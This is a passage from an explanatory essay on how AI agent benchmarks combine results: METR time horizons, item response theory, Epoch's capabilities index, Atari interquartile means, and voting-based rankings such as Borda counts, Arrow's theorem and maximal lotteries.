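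ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR made a similar correction for some benchmarks in its comparison across domains. It did not do so for its own tasks, on the grounds that many people failed because they lacked effort or relevant expertise, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is for a model. This is a fair reason to leave out some failures, but it does not justify treating a task that most experts fail as no harder than one they all finish, even if successful attempts at both take the same time.

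The people METR timed also knew less about each task than someone who does that work every day. METR therefore thinks an expert would probably be faster, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

These errors affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the ratio between any two agents' horizons would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the longest tasks would look too short and recent progress too slow. ErnestScribbler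 could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### How much the mix of tasks matters

In the example at the start of this section, adding short tasks changed the average but left the horizon at one hour. The horizon is independent of the mix of task lengths only if the curve accurately describes how success varies with length. Changing the kinds of task can also change the horizon, as the gap between programming and computer use shows. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in each direction.

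A few tasks can have a large effect near the top of the scale. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from the five tasks of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on them, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. By comparison, reversing the results on five of 228 equally weighted tasks would change an ordinary average by at most 2.2 percentage points.

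The trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, just inside the older estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

### Difficulty inferred from the agents' results

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, does without human times. It treats a task as hard if few agents pass it and an agent as able if it passes hard tasks, and it estimates both at once. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, an agent of ability a attempts a task of difficulty d with

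success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

An agent succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is 1 above the task's difficulty and 27% of the time when it is 1 below. METR's curve is a special case that uses the logarithm of human completion time as the difficulty.

The main advantage of estimating difficulty from agents' results, instead of from human completion time, is that a task can be harder or easier for AI than its length suggests. However, the resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 3 means nothing by itself. The model also assumes that one ability explains success on every task, and its difficulty estimates depend on which agents were tested. It doesn't solve the problem of saturation either, since it can't give a finite ability estimate to an agent that passes every task.

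Nguyen and Fithian calculated abilities from METR's data with a model of this kind. Once rescaled to METR's units, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. They were closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's method may therefore be measuring general ability on its tasks and expressing it in hours. If so, this supports METR's rankings but is a reason to be cautious about the hours.

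The same idea can combine benchmarks even when some models were tested on only some of them. Suppose model T scores 73% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y, while model U was tested only on Y and scores 50%. Both models average 50%, but T's results imply that Y is 2 units harder than X, and U's score on Y puts it 1 unit above T. The statistical model therefore predicts that U would score 88% on X.

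Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a related statistical model to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. The index can compare AI models released years apart, even if the older ones were never run on the newer benchmarks. Epoch AI has since revised the method. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

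The index assumes that one kind of ability underlies all its benchmarks. This is only roughly true, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 switch order when only software engineering benchmarks are counted. The index also scores models only relative to each other, so a two-point lead, unlike a two-hour lead in time horizon, doesn't correspond to an amount of human work.

### Hours on a benchmark and hours at work

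Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons to extend METR's chart to newer models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' use of AI. For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares estimates for the same models.

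The ratios for the same models are the fairer comparison, since a company's employees may not use the best model on the market. Even those ratios depend on converting an index score into hours in a range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. Some internal requests may also be impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses.

METR had already warned against reading its horizons as hours of ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to check. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and a gap of 33 to 41 times fits that expectation. The gap is strong evidence against using the chart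 to predict when AI will take over a job, but weak evidence against METR's measurements of the tasks in its suite.

The November update tests some of the missing kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon is hard to define for such tasks because the fit needs a clear pass or fail, and experts may disagree about whether a piece of work passes.

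## Medians, ranks and pairwise wins

A ranking only requires judging which of two pieces of work is better, and experts may agree on that even when they disagree about a pass mark. Ranking the agents on each task discards the size of every lead, so no task can dominate the total. Medians and trimmed averages are less drastic ways to limit the influence of extreme tasks. Such tasks are still a problem on SWE-fficiency, where a few low speedups can have most of the weight in the overall score, according to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026).

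### What went wrong with Atari averages

Atari researchers ran into this problem early because their scores, scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1, have no upper limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) cites two programs that scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. On a set of 55 games, one such score adds more than 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing all the other games at human level. Many researchers therefore reported the median, but a program can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median.

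Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If there are several runs per game, the runs from all games go into one sorted list. In this example, a score of 1 is the human level.

| Agent | Scores on eight games | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 20 | 3.08 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
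| W | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

One game accounts for 81% of V's mean. Raising V's three zeros to 0.9 would leave its median at 1.00. The interquartile mean includes one of the three zeros, which is enough to put W ahead, but it excludes the other two. If V scored 0.9 on one of the games it failed, its interquartile mean would rise to 1.03 and V would lead again, while still failing a quarter of the games.

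The interquartile mean also works badly when each run only passes or fails, because an agent that passes at least 75% of its runs scores 100% and one that passes 25% or fewer scores zero. According to Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, most agent benchmarks record a single pass or fail per run, which rules out the interquartile mean for much current work.

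A performance profile keeps more information by plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold. KernelBench's fast_p is such a profile for speedups. In the example, V exceeds 0.5 on 62.5% of the games and W on all of them, but V exceeds 1 on 50% and W on 25%. The two curves cross, so the better agent depends on which level of performance matters. An agent whose curve was higher everywhere would also lead on the mean, the median and the interquartile mean, but Agarwal and colleagues note that this is rare on benchmarks with many tasks.

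They also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With the human level as the target, the gap is 0.39 for V and 0.14 for W. It equals 1 minus the mean score after capping each score at 1, so it ranks agents in the same order as a capped average.

### How the reported rankings changed

Agarwal and colleagues tested how reliable published medians were by training five programs 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers had used three to five runs. A median from so few runs is noisy and biased. For one program, SPR, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival. Reliable medians would have taken 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups could run. With the interquartile mean, bootstrap intervals were much narrower, and researchers could detect the same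 improvement with far fewer runs.

Several published claims became doubtful or changed direction:

- Published medians put a program called OTR above another called DER, but the larger set of runs suggested that DER might be better.
- A third program, CURL, had appeared to beat DER, mainly because its developers reported the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. Under the same protocol, DER was better.
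- On six simulated robot-control tasks, most programs did not consistently rank above the ones they had claimed to improve on.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest comparing two programs directly by the probability of improvement, the chance that one outscores the other on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 computer games, the program UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of outscoring PLR, a program it was reported to surpass. The measure ignores the size of an improvement, so it is 100% whether one program beats the other by 1% or doubles the other's score on every task.

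### Profiles in agent benchmarks

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends the interquartile mean and the performance profile. Some benchmarks for language-model agents use a different profile, which compares each agent with the best one on the same task. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, took this method from *MLGym*, by Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025). Where higher scores are better, let

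r = best agent's score / this agent's score.

For each value of τ, the profile then gives the share of tasks on which log₁₀ r is at most τ. The area under the profile is the total. An agent with half the best score on a task has r = 2 and log₁₀ r ≈ 0.30.

The area is closely related to the geometric mean. If every agent has a valid score on every task and the area starts at r = 1, then

area = largest τ − average of log₁₀ r.

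The best scores are the same for every agent, so this ranks agents in the same order as the geometric mean of their scores. That no longer holds when a model has no valid score on a task, because MLE-Dojo then bases the model's ratio on the lowest valid score of any model. Adding a weak model can therefore change the order of two stronger ones, as on the AIRS-Bench scale.

The area also measures agents only relative to each other. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which evaluates agents on MLGym's 13 tasks, therefore follows MLGym's convention and also reports whether an agent beats the baseline supplied with each task.

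### Average rank, win rate and Borda count

The Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist, gives an agent one point for every agent it beats on a task. With n agents, the best on a task gets n − 1 points and the worst gets none. The mean win rate is the share of all such comparisons that an agent wins, and the average rank is its mean position across tasks. If there are no ties,

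win rate = Borda count / (number of tasks × (n − 1)) = (n − average rank) / (n − 1).

All three measures therefore produce the same ranking, and an agent's result in each depends on which other agents take part. Suppose agents X and Y attempt five tasks and agent Z joins later.

| Agent | Score on each of tasks 1–3 | Score on each of tasks 4–5 | Win rate without Z | Win rate with Z | Average rank with Z | Borda count with Z |
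|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 1.8 | 6 |
| Y | 70 | 60 | 40% | 70% | 1.6 | 7 |
| Z | 40 | 50 | – | 20% | 2.6 | 2 |

X leads until Z is added, and then Y leads. Z scores below Y on every task, so it cannot rank first, but on tasks 4 and 5 it scores between Y and X, which moves X from second to third.

The new order is arguably better, because Y leads by 30 points on its winning tasks while X leads by only 10 on its own, and Y has the higher mean score (66 to 60). But this result was luck, because Z would have increased X's lead if it had scored 75 on tasks 1 to 3 and 20 on tasks 4 and 5. The developer of Y could also have submitted Z deliberately to put Y ahead.

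In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found changes like this in results from HELM, a large Stanford University benchmark of language models. They ordered 15 models by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of output on the history questions. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had led. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

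Missing results can also change a ranking based on average win rates. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model with win rates of 90%, 90% and 0% on three datasets, and another with 80% on all three. The second model leads by 80% to 60% on average. If the first model's developer doesn't report the third dataset and the benchmark averages only the available results, the first model leads with 90%.

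### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some defect of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, no method that uses only each task's ranking can meet all these conditions:

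- Universality: the method works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- Pareto efficiency: if every task puts one model above another, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models in the result depends only on how each task orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task decides every comparison.

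Win rates, average ranks and Borda counts don't satisfy independence, as the example of X, Y and Z shows. Majority comparison of each pair of agents does, since a new agent can't change the number of tasks on which X beats Y, but this method can produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found one in HELM's logic questions, using three measures in place of tasks. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. When the researchers searched groups of three measures, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

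Giving up non-dictatorship can be sensible when the voters are measures instead of tasks. The planning contest that ranks entrants by correct solutions and uses other measures only to break ties makes correctness a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Gordienko and colleagues prefer to give up universality, because real measures don't disagree in every possible way. Majority voting produces no cycles if the rankings are single-peaked. This means that the models can be lined up, for example from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. A designer can check for this condition before relying on majority voting, but it held in all 57 subjects for fewer than half of the combinations of models and measures they examined (1,426 of 3,486).

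The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses more than rankings. If the anchors are fixed, adding an agent can't change the other agents' averages. However, averaging requires the tasks to have a common scale.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt went on to measure how unstable benchmark rankings are. They define diversity as the degree to which tasks disagree about the order of models. For n tasks and m models,

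diversity = 1 − 12D / (n²(m³ − m)),

where D is the sum of squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. It is 0 if all the tasks give the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the example with X, Y and Z, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, so D is 1 + 4 + 9, or 14, and the diversity is 0.72.

The paper defines sensitivity as the largest shift it could produce in the overall ranking by making changes that should not matter. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, it ranked the top fifth of the models and then added whichever weaker models disturbed that order most. For seven benchmarks that average scores, it replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on a task but should keep their order. The table shows three of these seven benchmarks.

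| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of model pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move a top model at least half the length of the ranking.

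Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, since a benchmark whose tasks all agree will be stable. The changes are also worst cases, and some are hardly irrelevant, since replacing 99% of a task's answers nearly removes the task from the average. But under much milder changes, which kept at least half of the answers on each of OpenLLM's six tasks, one of its 100 models could still move about 45 places. Those changes are equivalent to weights that differ by at most a factor of two.

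These benchmarks all test language or image models on fixed problems, but the argument applies equally to agents. A designer who adds varied tasks to measure general ability should expect the ranking to depend more on the weights.

### Voting methods for agents

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues propose choosing a voting rule by the properties it guarantees. They emphasise three:

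- If one agent beats every other agent on a majority of tasks, it should come first. Voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner.
- Adding near-copies of an agent should not change the result.
- If two separate sets of tasks agree on the winner, combining them should not change it.

The Borda count guarantees only the last of these. In the five-task example, X is the Condorcet winner because it beats both Y and Z on three tasks, but Y has the higher Borda count. Near-copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings. Lanctot and colleagues imagine that agent A beats agent B 55% of the time and agent C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

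This weakness matters for contests with many similar entries. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used Elo ratings to choose five finalists. Entrants submitted only the software around a language model, so some entries could realistically have been near-copies.

Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which have all three properties. A maximal lottery gives each agent a probability of being picked. These probabilities are set so that an agent picked this way wins, on average, at least as many comparisons as it loses against an agent picked using any other probabilities. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 100%. Three agents that beat each other in a cycle by equal margins get a third each. To produce a full ranking, the method removes the agents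 with positive probabilities and repeats the calculation on the rest.

Nine voting rules all placed Rainbow first among eight programs tested on 54 Atari games, even though no two games ranked the programs in the same order. Only A3C changed position relative to the others, ranging from second under a rule that counts only first places to fifth under the Borda count. On AgentBench, a set of eight agent tasks, GPT-4 came first under every rule. When there is a clear leader, the choice of rule mainly affects the places below it.

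The rules differed more in how well they predicted results. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of the board game Diplomacy using about 28,000 games and tested the rankings on 3,000 others. Ranking players by how many opponents they beat more often than not gave the best predictions, while the Borda count did worse than Elo.

Later work looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Finding it exactly is impractical with many agents, since even 16 agents have about 21 trillion possible orders. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) approximates this ranking by giving each agent a rating and adjusting the ratings gradually. Across 865 sets of votes, its rankings differed from the best ones on 0% to 4.3% of pairs on average. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to rank game-playing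 programs, treating each game as one voter.

An overall winner may be the wrong choice for a particular task. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) finds that GPT-5 wins the combined vote on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but has zero probability in the best lottery for some individual problems. The paper proposes choosing agents separately for each context.

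### What ranks gain and lose

The main argument for ranks is that they need no common scale. In Atari's skiing game, every program in the comparison by Lanctot and colleagues scored below −10,000 points, far outside the range of the other games. With ranks, skiing counts as one vote out of 54, and its scores need no anchors.

Ranks can also make a leaderboard harder to game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to rank it first. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, a typical model needed 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under the median. Under the win rate, a very high score on one task can't make up for losses on many others. But the calculation keeps the set of rival models fixed, so it leaves out adding weak models, the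 manipulation to which win rates are most vulnerable.

The main argument against ranks is that they treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 50. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded scores may contain useful information. Many small leads are also noise. Dong and colleagues found that neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software faults, differ by less than the errors in its tests. Huang concludes that close ranks on agent leaderboards often don't justify naming a winner. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks agents by people's pairwise judgements, gives an agent a range of ranks when the data can't determine its exact position. In its sample leaderboard, the top agent has a rank of "1 to 2" and the next "1 to 3".

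HELM, once the best-known benchmark to use win rates, no longer always uses them. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports mean scores, which a reader can interpret without knowing which other models were tested.

Ranks are least suited to measuring how far agents are from human performance. Lanctot and colleagues included humans as another candidate when ranking Atari agents, but the human's place varied with the voting rule. Comparing each agent only with people avoids this. In GDPval, a test of professional work described by Xu and colleagues, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work as good or better. But a model whose work is always slightly worse than the professional's would score 0%, the same as one whose work is useless.
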